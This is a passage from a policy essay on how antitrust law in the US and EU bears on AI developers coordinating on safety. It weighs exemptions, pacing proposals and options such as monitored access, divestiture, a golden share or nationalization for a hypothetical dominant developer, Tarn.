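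Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. According to Clubic, however, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law permits restraints ancillary to a legitimate joint project. His argument works well for a two-week delay while companies jointly test a fix, but less well for a bare promise to train more slowly.

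Sharing safety findings is much less risky. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes their statement as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Tarn could tell a rival how a jailbreak works without telling it when the next model will launch or what it will cost.

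The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust worries may already limit cooperation between AI developers. The suggestion is based on a 2025 joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models but no unreleased ones. This is weak evidence, because each company also had trade secrets to protect.

EU law reaches similar results through Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit production or technical development. In 2008 the European Court of Justice considered a plan by Ireland's largest beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter. The processors wanted to rescue an industry with too many plants, but the Court held that the plan's object was still anticompetitive. Tarn and its rivals could expect the same ruling if they agreed to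 train fewer models.

They could then ask for an exemption under the same article. They would have to prove that the agreement improved production or promoted progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed only necessary restrictions and left real competition in place. A safer model might meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet if most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, such as hospital patients.

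The EU automatically exempts some joint research from its antitrust rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the regulation's reasoning that cooperation is most likely to help when the partners bring complementary skills. But competitors with a combined market share above 25 percent generally can't use the exemption, and it doesn't cover agreements to limit output.

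The EU has also punished companies for agreeing to be less careful. According to Clubic, carmakers that had worked together on cleaning exhaust fumes agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers would therefore be wise to agree only on minimum safeguards and leave each company free to do more.

### Exemptions and the calls for pacing

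US companies already have partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages if the companies notify the government. A shared laboratory for testing models could qualify, but the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects exchanges about cyber threats. It runs only until December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, though the House has voted to extend it through 2035.

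Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, but they can't collectively stop work to force Congress to act, at least if they want something for themselves. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their pay.

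In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress. He said that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that a footnote in the essay mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call, but the companies don't agree that they need new legal protection. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and didn't need a waiver to do so. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators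 about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Officials were skeptical. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that asking for regulation and an exemption together sounded like "moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance.

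Ferguson has good reason to be suspicious, because a pause would protect whoever was ahead when it began. But officials who say existing law is enough mostly mean safety research and information sharing, and a binding agreement on pace would still be risky. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would partly cover such an agreement. According to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would allow limited coordinated delays to address defined AI security risks if the companies notify the Justice Department. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the risks worse.

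The bill provides an affirmative defense, so a rival could still sue and Tarn would have to prove that it qualified. In September, Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defense bill (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). Congress had not passed the defense bill by early December.

Felstead prefers a statute that makes every developer stop at a stated danger threshold, because developers who are obeying a law aren't conspiring. This is the better approach for a long pause, because companies could supply evidence and smaller developers could object, but a public body would decide when the pause began and ended. A safe harbor is more useful in the first few days of an emergency, when developers need to share information before any agency has acted.

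### A method for choosing

A regulator can work through five steps:

1. Name the harm and its cause. Misuse by customers, theft of the weights and exclusion of rivals need different remedies.
2. Find out who controls the cause. It may be Tarn, its cloud company or its shareholders.
3. Choose the lightest measure that would change what that party does.
4. Check the effect on the other aim. A safety regulator should ask who would gain market power, and a competition authority should ask who would gain access to something dangerous.
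5. Decide what evidence would end the measure or justify a heavier one.

Suppose a developer, Tarn, has a model that can break into most hospital networks. Tarn also sells 70 percent of the AI tools that businesses use to find flaws in their own software, and a cloud company that owns 15 percent of Tarn supplies it with chips but refuses to supply its rivals. The regulator considers four measures. Monitored access would require Tarn to keep its weights private and its safeguards on, vet its customers and serve qualified rivals at a fair price. Separation would require the cloud company to sell its stake. A golden share would let the government veto publishing the weights or moving them abroad. Under nationalization, the state would buy all of Tarn.

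| | Monitored access | Separation | Golden share | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Much of the misuse by customers; little effect on theft | None directly | Publication or transfer abroad; no effect on daily misuse | Possibly the most, if the state runs and guards the model well |
| Effect on rivals | They can use the model but depend on Tarn | They get a fairer chance to rent chips | Small | They compete with a company the state owns |
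| Cost and compensation | $100 million a year for vetting and monitoring; little risk of a claim if the price is fair | The cloud company sells a $7.5 billion stake, perhaps at a discount | No purchase price if Tarn agrees; a possible claim if it doesn't | About $50 billion |
| Speed | Weeks if Tarn agrees or a law exists | Usually years | Weeks if Tarn agrees; otherwise a new statute | A new statute, then days |
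| Reversibility | High, except for what rivals have already copied | Low | High on paper, if officials will give up the veto | Low, especially if researchers leave |
| Risk of state abuse | Moderate, because officials may influence who gets access | Low, because a court supervises a single sale | Moderate to high, depending on what the veto covers | Highest |

Monitored access is the best first step because it addresses misuse, the most urgent danger, and helps rivals without giving them the weights. If misuse would otherwise cause $2 billion of damage a year, and monitoring prevented 80 percent of it at a cost of $100 million, the public would avoid $1.6 billion of damage a year.

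If state ownership prevented 90 percent, it would avoid another $200 million a year. The government would get a company for its $50 billion, so the purchase price isn't simply a loss. But if researchers left and Tarn lost a fifth of its value, taxpayers would lose $10 billion, as much as the extra safety would save in 50 years. These figures are invented, but a government that wants to nationalize a laboratory should be able to produce its own estimates.

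Separation addresses a different problem, the cloud company's favoritism, so the authority can pursue it at the same time. The authority might first order the company to rent chips on equal terms, which would be faster than separation but harder to police. If the cloud company sells its stake, the buyer needs vetting too, since a foreign government might want the stake.

A golden share adds little if a statute already forbids developers from publishing dangerous weights. The statute would also bind Tarn's rivals, and it would give officials less leverage over Tarn's other decisions than a golden share would. A golden share is more useful as a stopgap when Congress hasn't acted and Tarn is willing to grant one.

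Separating the agency that requests a restriction from the body that grants it can reduce the risk of abuse in every case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which only a federal judge could block a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause over $1 billion of damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The draft would have prevented an order like the one in June, but Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, proposed the threshold, and it might be too high for a danger that officials can't yet measure.

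A state that owned Tarn would also need limits on its own use of the model. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes Senate bills that would restrict the military's use of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons. A nationalization law should include similar restrictions from the start.

Nationalization is the best choice only in unusual circumstances. Suppose a foreign intelligence service will almost certainly steal the weights from any private company, the government can protect them, and the country needs the model to defend its hospitals. Even then, the government might need to buy only the model and the chips it runs on, not all of Tarn. If the country doesn't need the model, suspending it or deleting the weights would cost much less.

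### If the danger or the dominance disappears

Suppose Tarn is still dominant, but good tests show that its model can't help much with serious attacks. The regulator then no longer has a reason to vet customers beyond ordinary fraud checks. A competition authority that proves Tarn has excluded rivals can order broader access. If the cloud company's favoritism continues, separation becomes the strongest of the four measures. Publishing an older model's weights might even be a reasonable remedy, though Tarn would lose its trade secret in them. A golden share or nationalization would need another justification, such as giving the public part of the profits.

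Suppose the model is dangerous, but Tarn has 15 percent of the market and six rivals have equally capable models. The rivals don't need access to Tarn's model, and selling the cloud company's stake wouldn't make anyone safer. Restricting Tarn alone would mostly send attackers to its competitors. The regulator should apply the same safeguards, vetting and security standards to every model with the dangerous ability.

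*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill of this general kind, which would require twice-yearly outside audits of the largest developers and fines of up to $1 million a day. The maximum fine is about 3 percent of Tarn's revenue, so it might need to be higher for an urgent danger. A pause would also have to cover all seven companies, preferably by statute, because one law could achieve what would otherwise take seven negotiations over golden shares.

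If the model is neither dangerous nor dominant, none of the four measures is justified, and Tarn should face the same consumer, copyright and merger laws as anyone else.

The regulator often won't know which of these situations it is in. When it doesn't, it should start with confidential testing and monitored access, because it can relax both if the danger turns out to be small. It shouldn't order Tarn to share its weights while the tests are running, even if the case for more competition looks strong, because it couldn't get the weights back if the tests showed they were dangerous.
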